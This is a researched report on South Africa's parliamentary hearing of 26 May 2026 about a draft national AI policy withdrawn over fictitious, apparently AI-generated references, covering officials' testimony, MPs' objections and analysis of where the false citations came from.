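# The parliamentary hearing of 26 May 2026 on South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

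## The draft policy, its withdrawal and the call for an explanation

On 26 May 2026 South Africa's minister of communications and digital technologies, Solly Malatsi, and officials from his department explained to a committee of Parliament how a draft national policy on artificial intelligence came to cite works that do not exist. The department had published the draft for comment on 10 April, after Cabinet approved it. Malatsi withdrew it sixteen days later, after a civil society group and a news outlet had each found invented journal articles in its reference list. The officials told MPs that the department had not noticed the problem until the press reported it, an explanation the MPs found inadequate.

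### The department, the minister and the committee

According to *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026), the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) is responsible for leading South Africa's digital transformation through policy and regulation, and a national AI policy is among its main tasks. The minister sets the department's direction and answers for it politically, while the director-general, a senior civil servant, runs it. This division matters because, after the fictitious references came to light, Malatsi told the director-general to find out who was responsible, while MPs wanted to hear from Malatsi. By the end of April Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani was speaking for the department as director-general, though an acting director-general, Omega Shelembe, had signed the draft's foreword on 9 April.

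Parliament oversees each department through a portfolio committee, a standing group of MPs from several parties. The DCDT answers to the Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies. Under section 56 of the Constitution, a committee may summon anyone to give evidence on oath or produce documents, and may require any person or institution to report to it. Under section 92, ministers are accountable to Parliament individually and collectively. A committee cannot dismiss a minister or discipline officials, which are matters for the president and the department respectively. The committee did not need to compel anyone for the May hearing, since Malatsi had asked to appear. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced that the committee had "invited" the department to account, and did not mention a summons or an oath.

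Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), which in 2024 joined the African National Congress (ANC) and several smaller parties in a coalition, the government of national unity. Khusela Sangoni Diko, who chairs the committee and so leads Parliament's oversight of the minister, is an MP for the ANC, which governs with the DA but competes against it in elections. According to the technology news site TechCentral, the affair was particularly embarrassing for the DA because it had entered the coalition promising better governance and accountability than the ANC had delivered. The pursuit of party advantage probably influenced much of what politicians later said about the affair, but it has no bearing on whether the references were real.

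### What the draft proposed

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) set out a programme under six "pillars": skills and infrastructure, growth and jobs, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, culture and international ties, and human-centred deployment. It proposed seven new bodies: a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, an AI Regulatory Authority, an ombudsperson's office, a National AI Safety Institute, a monitoring centre for public services, and an insurance "superfund". The superfund, modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund, would compensate people harmed by AI systems when liability is hard to establish. Riskier uses would face stricter rules, an approach taken partly from the European Union's AI Act. Tax breaks, grants and subsidies would attract private companies,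 and the department would be the policy's custodian and oversee compliance. The draft called for human oversight of critical AI decisions, "especially in Generative AI", and said that AI should not replace human decision-making in critical government functions. It was described in its own text as a work in progress, building on a 2024 policy framework and 32 submissions about that framework. The draft had critics before anyone looked at its references. TechCentral reported that the technology investor Stafford Masie objected to creating so much new governance structure before government had committed any money to computing infrastructure.

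### How outsiders found the fictitious references

The draft ends with a list of 67 references. Number 9 is fictitious, meaning that the work it cites does not exist. It is listed as an article on legal frameworks for AI in South Africa by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* for 2022, volume 41, issue 2, pages 207 to 217. The journal is real, but its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, confirmed in News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) that it had published no such article, and that nobody with the surname Burman had ever published there.

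A hallucination is false but plausible content that a generative AI system produces. A typical example is an invented article in a real journal. Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that large language models are prediction tools. When asked for a scholarly text, he explained, they generate sources and citations that would make it look credible, whether or not those sources exist. The problem was familiar by 2026, and *The AI policy that AI broke* (Ndlovu, 2026) pointed to earlier cases in American courts and Australian government reports.

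Most of the press used the two terms interchangeably. But a person can also make up a reference, so an article's absence from a journal does not by itself prove that a machine invented it. Griffiths called entry 9 "definitely an AI hallucination", but an editor can confirm only that the article never appeared. In April, the claim that AI had invented the references was a strong inference from how the entries looked and from what language models commonly do.

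Tyronne McCrindle is the executive director of Article One, an organisation that campaigns for public participation in government. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he recounts that he first wrote to Malatsi to request more time for public comment, partly because the policy was complex and the public had too little background information on the impact of AI. Some days later, somebody told him that one of the journals in the reference list was fictitious. He looked more closely and found six entries that seemed to be fabricated. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension, he wrote to the minister again about these entries. He argued that the failure to check the sources already indicated negligence and that the public now needed extra time to verify the whole document. He also asked for copies of the 32 submissions,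 including those from Microsoft and Huawei, so that people could judge how far companies had influenced the policy.

Article One's letter to the minister came before the News24 report, which turned the matter into national news. News24 presented its findings as an exclusive, and MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) credits it with the exposure, but the same article dates the letter to Friday 24 April and the report to the next day. The two may have arisen independently, since News24 had put questions to journal editors and the department before it published, and must therefore have begun its check before the Saturday. The order has some bearing on the officials' later claim that they learned of the problem from the press, because Article One's letter, unlike News24's questions, did not come from the press. No published account establishes when anyone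 in the minister's office read the letter.

News24 checked all 67 entries. It searched for the journals, looked for the articles in the issues cited, and asked editors. It also enlisted Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, who checked three citations and concluded that they did not exist. He then checked the same three with an AI tool and got the same result. The AI check adds little, since the reliability of AI tools was itself in question, but the editors' replies are about the strongest evidence available that an article does not exist. News24 could not establish exactly how many entries were fictitious, but it put the number at six or more and printed five examples.

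Article One's letter, which MyBroadband reproduced in part, lists six entries. Four of them (5, 9, 10 and 56) are also on the other list, so the two lists contain seven different entries in total.

| Entry | Authors and year given | Journal given | Public evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Babatunde and Mnguni, 2023 | *AI Policy Journal* | Searches found neither the journal nor the article |
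| 9 | Burman and Sewpersadh, 2022 | *South African Journal of Philosophy* | Managing editor: never published |
| 10 | Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh, 2022 | *AI & Society* | Editor-in-chief could not locate it; not on Google Scholar |
| 19 | Etale and Naidoo, 2021 | *African Journal of Public Affairs* | Article One's letter |
| 22 | Fourie and Botha, 2021 | *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development* | Article One's letter |
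| 33 | Karr and Smith, 2023 | *Journal of African Law* | Not in the issue given, nor apparently in any other journal |
| 56 | Smith and Mahomed, 2021 | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | Managing editor: never published |

Seven of the 67 entries are fictitious. That is a little over a tenth, which fits the figure of "at least 10%" in *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper. The proportion somewhat understates the problem, because 28 of the entries are submissions that companies, public bodies and individuals made on the 2024 framework. The seven fictitious entries are more than one in six of the remaining 39, where a reader would look for research.

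It is hard to say what the drafters used these seven for. The body of the draft has 24 footnotes, most of them attached to textbook definitions of AI and machine learning, and none leads to any of the seven. No proposal in the draft visibly rests on them. The department argued something similar when News24 first approached it. It replied that it was reviewing the list to see how "minor referencing discrepancies" might have arisen, and that these "technical referencing matters" did not affect the substance, integrity or policy direction of the draft. This argument has some merit on substance but much less on integrity, because a reference list is meant to show what the drafters consulted, and nobody can have consulted an article that does not exist. Fourie expected doubts about the references to spread to the credibility of the entire document. Verhoef also objected to the lack of disclosure,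 since the drafters had not stated that they had used AI or what they had used it for. Malatsi himself would shortly complain about a lack of verification, meaning checks that each cited work exists and supports the claim that cites it.

### From the withdrawal to the hearing

Malatsi did not withdraw the draft at first. On Saturday 25 April he wrote on X that he had asked the director-general to investigate and to act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. Diko replied on X that he should withdraw the draft at once and give it a rigorous review, "without using ChatGPT this time". She told him to stop looking for a scapegoat, "or should we say a scape-bot?" Dean Macpherson, the DA minister of public works, dismissed this as grandstanding. Criticism also came from outside the ANC.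 Phumzile van Damme, the DA's shadow minister of communications before she left the party in 2021, called for withdrawal too, and TechCentral reported that she rejected any suggestion that a junior official was to blame. In her view, both the department and the ministry had failed.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on the Sunday evening. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, reported his announcement that internal questions had confirmed "various fictitious sources" in the reference list. He did not say how many there were or identify them. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, so within two days he had contradicted the point his own department had made in its defence. He was more careful than many of his critics about the cause. In the full text, which appears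 in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he wrote that "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He promised that those responsible for drafting and quality assurance would face "consequence management", the South African public service's term for investigating and disciplining officials after a failure. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) noted that he did not say when a new draft would appear. In an interview with the public broadcaster, which MyBroadband reported on 27 April, he apologised to the country and accepted responsibility, as executive authority, for a lack of robust oversight.

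This did not satisfy the ANC. In the ANC Parliamentary Caucus' *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of 28 April, its study group on communications, made up of ANC MPs working on the subject, demanded that Malatsi appear before the portfolio committee at the earliest opportunity. It also wanted him to give Parliament a full account of the internal review, including which officials had drafted the document and assured its quality, and what disciplinary steps had followed. Finally, it called on the DCDT to commit to a redraft that relied on human expertise and genuine consultation. The study group asserted that internal investigations had confirmed that AI-generated citations were inserted and passed unchecked through several layers of review. Malatsi had confirmed only that the sources were fictitious, and had offered AI as the likeliest explanation. The group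 did not mention that the president and the ANC's own ministers had approved the draft in Cabinet, as MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026) pointed out.

Malatsi wrote to Diko on the same day. In the letter, which Mzekandaba quotes, he told her about the withdrawal and the investigation he had ordered, and asked to meet the committee "once the investigation and corrective plan have been finalised". The department says he sent it before the ANC group issued its statement, but both documents are dated 28 April and there is only the department's word for the order. The ANC wanted the minister to appear before MPs immediately, with the facts as they stood, whereas Malatsi proposed to wait until the investigation and plan were finished.

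Over the next four weeks, the department suspended two officials and the minister appointed an expert panel to review the draft. On 25 May the Parliament of South Africa announced a virtual meeting for nine o'clock the next morning on the circumstances of the withdrawal. The committee asked the department to address the implications of the withdrawal, the way forward to a credible and consultative policy, and consequence management. These items focused more on the future than the ANC group's demands did. None specifically covered who reviewed the draft and how, although the department could hardly explain the circumstances of the withdrawal without addressing that question.

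### The formal end of the draft

The draft was still formally open for comment on the day of the hearing, because Malatsi's announcement of 26 April had not cancelled his notice publishing it in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. On 5 June Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the presidency, told reporters that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports her explanation that this would allow a rework, so that the policy would achieve its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. She mistakenly placed the draft's publication in March. Cabinet considered the draft on 25 March and again on 1 April, and *South Africa* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Bowmans, records that Ntshavheni announced Cabinet's approval on 2 April. Malatsi published the draft on 10 April.

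Malatsi signed the formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), on 4 June. It took effect only when it appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, 47 days after he publicly announced the withdrawal and two days after the deadline for comments on the draft. MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) described the delay as unexplained, and more puzzling because the notice was only two paragraphs long. The department may have thought that Cabinet, which had approved the draft, also had to approve its withdrawal, but no official has publicly given that reason.

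## What the department told MPs, and why they were not satisfied

### The meeting and the reports of it

The committee scheduled its meeting on 26 May from nine until one. According to Parliament of South Africa's *Meetings of Committees* (2026), the schedule for that week, MPs had to cover the AI policy, adopt two earlier sets of minutes, hear the department on a bill to amend the Electronic Communications Act, and consider a report on a round table about podcasters. The press coverage does not give the length of the AI item.

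Malatsi led the delegation. Jordan-Dyani spoke as director-general, and Jeanette Morwane explained how the department would produce a new draft. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) gives Morwane's title as acting deputy director-general, but Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives it as acting chief director, which is more junior.

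Accounts of what the three said come from journalists, not a transcript, although the committee did have minutes, which Parliament listed for adoption on 5 June. The journalists mostly agree on the substance but not always on the words. The Citizen, for instance, quoted Malatsi as saying that Parliament would keep a prominent role in finalising the policy, while Mzekandaba quoted him as saying that the department would. Mzekandaba's version is more likely to be right, because Malatsi was talking about a drafting team inside the department.

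### What the department presented

Malatsi told MPs that the department had not known about the fictitious references until News24 exposed them. MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa's botched AI policy announced* (2026) quotes him as saying "we did not pick up issues with internal processes up until they were exposed". "Internal processes" is probably a slip for "references", either his or a transcriber's. In TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink*, he says that the department "had not picked up that there were issues with the references" before the news reports. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) paraphrases him to the same effect. There is little doubt, then, that he admitted the department's own checks had found nothing before publication and nobody there had noticed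 anything in the two weeks that followed.

The admission is slightly too simple, because News24's questions and Article One's letter both came before News24's report, so the department probably heard about the problem a little before the public did. TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026) reports Malatsi's statement that the problem had become clear to the department "more so after the News24 exposé", which is consistent with some earlier knowledge. Either way, the warning came from outside the department. The timing matters more for his next claim, that the department had "immediately" contacted the director-general and the officials working on the policy to establish whether the allegation was true. It may have done so, but its first reply to News24 had also played the problem down as "minor referencing discrepancies". MPs do not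 seem to have asked about that reply or about Article One's letter.

Malatsi put the number of affected references at "at least up to a maximum of six". The wording is unclear, and six is one too low. Article One had listed six in April, and News24 had given six as a minimum. A month into its own investigation, the department was apparently still using an outside figure.

Malatsi was firmer about the cause than he had been in April, when he called unverified AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation. According to TechAfrica News, he now said that the department had discovered "a massive oversight" and a failure to disclose the use of AI in formulating the policy, "and most importantly in the references". Jordan-Dyani later traced the references to another source, so Malatsi's firmness may have been premature. Malatsi described the damage as a "major stain" that put the document's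 credibility in question, and TechCabal reported that he extended this to government policymaking as a whole. Jordan-Dyani called the incident "highly regrettable". The department's presentation described the withdrawal as "a necessary act of accountability", according to The Citizen.

The rest of what the department told MPs was mostly about remedies. Malatsi introduced the expert panel, which would review the withdrawn draft and check that its references were genuine. Morwane said the panel's role would be advisory and set out a timetable for releasing a revised draft to the public in January 2027. Jordan-Dyani described internal rules on the use of AI.

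Malatsi also defended the content of the withdrawn draft, which he wanted to keep as the basis of the new one. He argued that much of its substance "had not been widely contested" until the references came to light. This is weak evidence of agreement, because he withdrew the draft sixteen days into a comment period of about two months, and people with objections had no reason to hurry. The ANC Parliamentary Caucus said in its statement of 28 April that its study group had still been preparing its own public participation process, on which it meant to base its comments on the draft. At least one investor had already publicly objected to the number of new institutions.

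### What MPs asked

Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC MP, asked whether the department had used AI at any point in developing the policy and, if so, whether there had been human oversight. Subrathie, the whip of the ANC's study group on communications, had issued the April statement in which the group said that internal investigations had already confirmed the use of AI-generated citations. His question suggests that the group did not have that confirmation, or at least that he wanted to hear it from the minister. The question about oversight was also awkward for the department, because the withdrawn draft had itself required human oversight of AI.

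Malatsi did not answer either half directly. ITWeb, a technology news site, reported him as saying that nothing at any stage had raised a red flag about undeclared AI or the references. He accepted that his oversight had fallen short, because "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and otherwise referred to the internal investigation. Jordan-Dyani supplied the fact that Subrathie had asked for, saying officials had indicated that they used ChatGPT to edit the document. Together, the two answers come close to a no on the question of oversight. Reviewers who did not know about the AI could not have supervised its use. The drafters who did know could have checked what ChatGPT produced, but neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani is on record as telling MPs whether the drafters had done so.

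Jordan-Dyani added that the department had identified the source of the fictitious references. Under further questioning, she said it was a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references*, a story taken from the news site IOL, reports that Diko, as chair, then asked her to confirm whether the suspended officials had taken a Chilean document that contained fictitious references, translated it, and let it find its way into "our national AI policy". Jordan-Dyani did not confirm this, replying that it was part of the continuing investigation.

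Adil Nchabeleng, of the opposition uMkhonto weSizwe Party (MK Party), was less hostile to the technology than the ANC group had been. He said AI was pervasive and unavoidable and that relying on it was not wrong in principle, but he asked what guidelines the department had for using it. Malatsi replied that anyone who uses AI must disclose it, and that the department also needs its own means of verification for cases where people do not, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". He said the department had fallen short on verification and that this had left it vulnerable. He cited no guideline that had been in force when officials wrote the draft.

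The coverage does not make clear whether the department had such rules even by the day of the hearing. Mzekandaba reported Jordan-Dyani as saying that the department was enforcing a framework that had already gone through its governance structures, whereas Moonstone reported that the department had begun to develop one.

In his most quoted remark from these exchanges, Malatsi said an honest reflection would show that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". ITWeb presents this as part of his answer to Nchabeleng, while Moonstone presents it as a response to MPs who doubted that the explanation could end with two officials when so many people had handled the draft. Moonstone's version gives the remark more weight. If the systems were half of the problem, the people who run and direct the department share responsibility, yet by late May only the two officials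 it had suspended had faced any consequence.

MPs also asked who had chosen the members of the expert panel and how, who would pay, and why the department needed outsiders at all. Malatsi said the members would work without pay, and conceded that the department lacked the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field.

### What they objected to

ITWeb does not name the MPs who complained about the presentation, so it is unclear how far the dissatisfaction extended beyond the ANC and the MK Party. Both parties compete with Malatsi's DA, and the coverage mentions no DA member of the committee, but the complaints can still be judged on their merits.

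MPs called the presentation too brief. This is hard to assess without its length or its slides, and the committee had itself put three other items on the morning's agenda. MPs had a stronger case when they complained that the department had concentrated on remedial steps rather than on what had really happened. The coverage supports this complaint. Journalists reported the names of all seven panel members, a list of the panel's tasks and a month-by-month timetable to January, but what they learned about the drafting came largely from answers to questions. Both ChatGPT and the Chilean document seem to have come up only after MPs pressed for a cause.

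The committee was partly responsible for this, because the three matters on its agenda mostly concerned what would follow the withdrawal. An official who followed those headings would have produced roughly the presentation that MPs found so inadequate. But the department could not claim to have been surprised, because Parliament had announced a briefing on the circumstances of the withdrawal, and Malatsi had written to Diko in April that the public interest required "a transparent explanation of the outcomes of this investigation".

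The hearing was later than the ANC group had wanted but earlier than Malatsi had proposed, so he had no findings from the investigation to present yet. That largely explains why he talked about the plan.

MPs were also concerned that the two suspended officials might become scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight. Diko had accused Malatsi of looking for a scapegoat as early as April. In a statement that month, reported by the Daily News (2026), the MK Party said such a policy passes through officials, advisers, legal teams, senior management and finally the minister. According to Moonstone, Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the department's aim was accountability and that it did not want the process to be punitive or to amount to scapegoating.

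Nobody outside the department could test that assurance while the investigation continued, but the department could have clarified whether the two suspended officials had drafted the policy or been responsible for checking it. Malatsi had promised in April that those responsible for drafting and those responsible for quality assurance would both face consequences. If both officials were drafters, then by the day of the hearing nobody had faced consequences for failing to check their work. The press reports do not record anyone telling MPs which job either official had done.

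### What was asked and what was answered

The committee had asked the department to account for three matters, and the ANC study group had made its own demands a month earlier. The department gave its best answers to the questions about the future.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What they got on 26 May | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | Implications of the withdrawal | An admission of damage to credibility, and a warning against a long period without a policy | Partly met |
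| The committee | The way forward to a credible, consultative policy | An expert panel, a timetable and a promise of public consultation | Met |
| The committee | Consequence management | Two suspensions and a disciplinary process, without names or findings | Partly met; the rest deferred |
| ANC study group | Malatsi's appearance at the earliest opportunity, to account fully | His appearance four weeks later, with an incomplete account | Partly met |
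| ANC study group | A full account of the internal review, including who drafted the document and who assured its quality | An admission that nobody had verified each reference; no names | Mostly deferred |
| ANC study group | A consultative redraft based on human expertise, without AI "shortcuts" | Outside experts and consultation, but no ban on AI | Partly met |

The last demand revealed a disagreement about whether using AI was wrong in itself. The ANC group had written as though it was. Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani both insisted that it was not, and that the fault lay in using AI without disclosing it or verifying the sources. Nchabeleng's remarks were closer to their view than to the ANC's. Given its view, the department could promise to supervise AI in the redraft, but it had no reason to promise not to use it.

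The largest gap concerns the internal review. MPs learned that it had failed but very little about what it had consisted of.

### The case for withholding detail

Jordan-Dyani gave a legal reason for saying so little. According to Moonstone, she said that public service rules and labour law governed the internal process, and that the department wanted to treat the two officials fairly while it continued. She stressed that precautionary suspension, which removes an official from duty during an investigation, carries no "presumption of guilt". She asked MPs to wait for the investigation to finish, and said it was in its final stages.

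This is a good reason for withholding the officials' names and the evidence against them. Publicity could prejudice a hearing, and it would be unjust to name someone before Parliament whom the department might later clear. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a description of the review. Without mentioning what either suspended official had done, the department could have told MPs how many stages the draft went through, which units were responsible for each, and whether any of them had a duty to check references. Perhaps it feared that the investigation would reach some of the reviewers, and that even a job title might identify them, but no journalist reported Jordan-Dyani making that argument.

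Her own answers were more likely to prejudice a hearing than an outline of the review would have been. When she told MPs about ChatGPT and the Chilean document, she described some of the conduct the department was investigating. She said much less about the people who had read and approved the draft. MPs who feared that two officials would take the blame for everyone could reasonably have left the meeting more worried.

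She promised the committee would receive updates as the process concluded. Relations between the committee and the department were still difficult six months later. According to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), published on 24 November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them.

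## Drafting: undisclosed ChatGPT use and a translated Chilean document

Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani gave MPs two explanations for the fictitious references: officials had used ChatGPT without saying so, and the references came from a Chilean document. Both may be true, but they can't both be the main explanation for where the references came from.

### The two explanations

Moonstone reported that Jordan-Dyani had learned about the ChatGPT editing from the two suspended officials. The coverage does not specify which version of ChatGPT they used, which parts of the draft they used it on or what instructions they typed, so the editing could have ranged from correcting commas to requesting a new bibliography.

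Malatsi described the use of AI more broadly. In his budget speech that month, he told MPs that generative AI "was used irresponsibly during the drafting of this policy", TechCentral reported. The broadcaster Channel Africa paraphrased his remark at the hearing about undisclosed AI in the references as AI use "in compiling the references". Compiling a list with ChatGPT involves asking it for sources, so on Malatsi's account ChatGPT is the likely origin of the references. Jordan-Dyani's account allows for another origin, because editing starts with an existing list.

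She then pointed to the Chilean document. In the fullest quotation, which Moonstone published, she said somebody had shared it with the officials, and called it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references". She did not say who had written or shared it, or whether the officials translated it themselves or used ChatGPT. Earlier in the meeting, ITWeb reported, she had said the department had been able to "locate and pinpoint" where the references came from. Yet she would not confirm to Diko that the false entries had come from the Chilean text, something the department should have known if it had pinpointed their source.

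If the officials copied the entries from the Chilean document, their own use of ChatGPT does little to explain where the entries came from, although an AI system might have invented them earlier for whoever wrote that document. If ChatGPT gave the officials the entries, the Chilean document is largely irrelevant.

The draft contains no visible trace of Chile. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies named Singapore's start-up accelerators, Canada's Strategic Innovation Fund and several European laws as models, but no Chilean policy, and the reference list has no Chilean or Spanish-language work. Officials can read a document for background without citing it, but it would be odd for them to take seven references from it and nothing else that a reader can recognise.

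There are clearer signs that someone rewrote parts of the text without comparing the result with the original. Many chapters contain both a list of proposals and a few paragraphs summarising it. In the chapter on the public sector, the list recommends pilot projects "to identify risks and refine strategies before widescale adoption". In the summary, the government runs pilots "to create risks prior to extending them across all". A paraphrasing tool or a tired official could have made this mistake. The sentence is poor evidence of ChatGPT in particular, which usually writes smoother English, but it suggests that nobody read the rewritten passages closely.

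### How a language model invents a reference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, based on the text so far and the patterns in its training data, then selects one of the more likely ones.

Suppose someone asks a language model to cite a scholarly article on AI law in South Africa. Its training data contained huge numbers of reference lists, so it readily produces the right form: surnames, initials, year, title, journal, volume, pages. Each part makes some continuations more likely than others. Given the topic and country, likely continuations include South African surnames, a title about balancing innovation with accountability, and a journal with "South African" in its name. The journal and year together then make a particular volume number more likely. This process will probably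 reproduce a real reference if an article on the subject appeared often enough in the training data. Otherwise, the same process assembles a reference from plausible parts. The model does not look up references in a library catalogue unless it is connected to a search tool and uses it.

Entry 9, the article by Burman and Sewpersadh, looks like a product of this process. Volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* is the correct volume for 2022, but a philosophy journal is a strange place for an article on legal frameworks. A person could also have invented this reference, but would have had to look up the volume or guess it correctly.

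Asking ChatGPT to format a reference list can introduce false references because the model usually writes out the entire list again, including entries that needed no change, and may alter any of them. For example, it may add page numbers to an entry that lacks them. Translation carries the same risk. If the user also asks the model to adapt the text for another country, it may replace foreign sources with local ones that do not exist. Asking it to add academic support is riskier still, because that calls for new references.

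Jake Linardon and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (2025). They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write six literature reviews, two on each of three psychiatric disorders, and then checked all 176 citations. The model had fabricated 35 of them, or 20 per cent. Of the 141 real works, 64 had errors in their citations, such as a wrong identifier. The rate of fabrication depended heavily on the subject:

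| Disorder | Citations | Fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 | 29% |

Depression has by far the largest literature of the three, so the model had more real articles to reproduce. The literature on South African AI regulation is very small, and a model without a search tool would probably do badly on it. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, but it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period when the fictitious references entered the draft.

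### Traces in the reference list

Comparing the draft with its predecessor narrows that period. The department's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (August 2024) has twelve references, all of which reappear in the 2026 draft, some with their original mistakes. Both lists, for example, misspell the surname of Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as "Russel". None of the seven fictitious entries is in the framework, so someone added them between August 2024 and April 2026.

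All seven are also among the eleven entries, out of 67 in the draft, that have their titles in quotation marks. All eleven are about AI in South Africa or Africa, none has a web address or other identifier, and no footnote cites any of them. The other four entries name law firms, Human Rights Watch and a technology news site, IT-Online. These four are not among the examples that News24 and Article One published, and may be genuine.

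Entry 27, one of those four, is two references run together, the first to Human Rights Watch and the second to IT-Online. The two would be adjacent in an alphabetical list of this group alone, but three other entries would separate them in the full list. The group therefore probably began as a separate list, where the line break between the two references was lost before someone merged it into the main list.

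The group contains twelve works if entry 27 is counted as two. Seven are journal articles, all fictitious. The other five are commentary or advocacy, and three mention the department's policy framework in their titles, so they cannot predate August 2024. If the group did begin as a single list, someone compiled it after that date.

All this suggests that someone added a batch of references, rather than ChatGPT garbling real ones while reformatting the list. If ChatGPT had rewritten all 67 entries, it would probably have made their format consistent and corrected "Russel". The drafters seem to have left the old references unchanged and inserted new ones among them. But it is impossible to tell from the printed list who or what produced the batch.

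There are also errors outside the batch. Entry 30 combines the number of an international standard on big data with the title of a standard on AI. The footnotes may need checking too. Footnote 23 cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah on the "futures triangle", a planning method, in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, but the reference list has a 2023 article by him in a different journal. The 2008 article may be real, but a check of the 67 entries would not have covered it.

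### Three possible routes

The false entries could have been in the original Chilean document, or they could have arisen during translation or later editing of the draft. Each possibility would have left different evidence.

| Route | What one would expect to find | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the Chilean source | The same seven entries in its bibliography | The document as the officials received it |
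| Created in translation | Real references in the Spanish text where the English has false ones | The Spanish text beside the saved translation |
| Added in later editing | No such entries in the Chilean text or its translation, and a batch that appears all at once in one version of the draft | Dated drafts and the officials' ChatGPT logs |

Diko put the first route to Jordan-Dyani. Its weakness is that a Chilean document would have had to cite seven articles about AI in Africa, most of them specifically about South Africa. A comparative study of several countries might do that, as might a document generated with AI for South African readers, but an ordinary Chilean policy paper almost certainly would not.

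The obvious candidate is Chile's national AI policy, but Jordan-Dyani is not on record as naming it and may have meant something else. The dates count against it as the source of the fictitious entries. Chile published the policy in 2021 and an update in May 2024. Four of the seven entries are dated 2022 or 2023, so the original edition could hardly have included them. Those dates don't rule out the update, but it could not have included all seven entries, because some discuss a South African framework published three months later.

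The second route requires more than translation. A translator, human or machine, normally leaves authors' names unchanged, but none of the fifteen authors in the seven entries has an obviously Spanish surname, and the journals named are English-language ones. For this route to work, somebody must have asked for an adaptation to South Africa, or the model must have made one unasked. Each false entry should then have a Chilean counterpart, perhaps an article on legal frameworks for AI in Chile in the case of entry 9. Checking the Spanish bibliography would quickly show whether these counterparts exist.

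Later editing best explains the reference list, as it would account for why the seven entries are all about Africa, why they share a format with recent South African commentary, and why the text never cites them. Dirk Brand, a legal consultant who has published research on responsible AI in government, suggested something similar in April. He told Currency, in *SA's AI policy needs a reboot — not a funeral, say analysts* (2026), that somebody had tried to finish the document, put it through a language model and failed to check what came out. Asked whether the drafters had written the policy first and then asked AI for academic support, he said this "could well be" what happened. Brand had no inside knowledge, so this is expert opinion rather than new evidence.

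This route does not explain why Jordan-Dyani brought up Chile. An official may have given ChatGPT the Chilean document and the South African draft together, and asked for a translation, a comparison or new text with sources. The false references would then have appeared in the same conversation as the Chilean material, and an official could honestly have remembered the Chilean document as their source. That would reconcile the two explanations, but it is speculation.

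A fourth possibility, which the officials do not seem to have raised in public, is that the references came from one of the 32 submissions the department received on the 2024 framework. The references combine commentary on the framework with articles about South African AI, as a submission might, and a company or individual could have used a chatbot to write one. Officials could check this by searching the submissions for the seven titles.

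The department should be able to settle much of this without relying on anyone's memory. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi said in September that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback "from the very first draft". If so, there were several drafts, and the ministry should have copies of some of them. Comparing their reference lists would show when the batch first appeared. The ChatGPT logs could be harder to obtain, especially if the officials used personal accounts or deleted their conversations. The Chilean document should be the easiest to produce, because the department told MPs that it had found it. The department could publish the document's bibliography without naming either official, and that would probably be enough to confirm or rule out the first route.

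### Statements since the hearing

Malatsi made his September remarks at GovTech 2026, a government technology conference. Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, presented them as the minister's clearest explanation yet. The admission in that title concerns how the references got past the draft's reviewers, not how they got into the draft. Jordan-Dyani had promised updates, but no finding on the origin of the references appears to have become public by late November.

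## Review by the department and the minister

Other people read the draft before Cabinet first considered it on 25 March, but none of them noticed a problem with the references, seven of which were fictitious.

### Who read the draft

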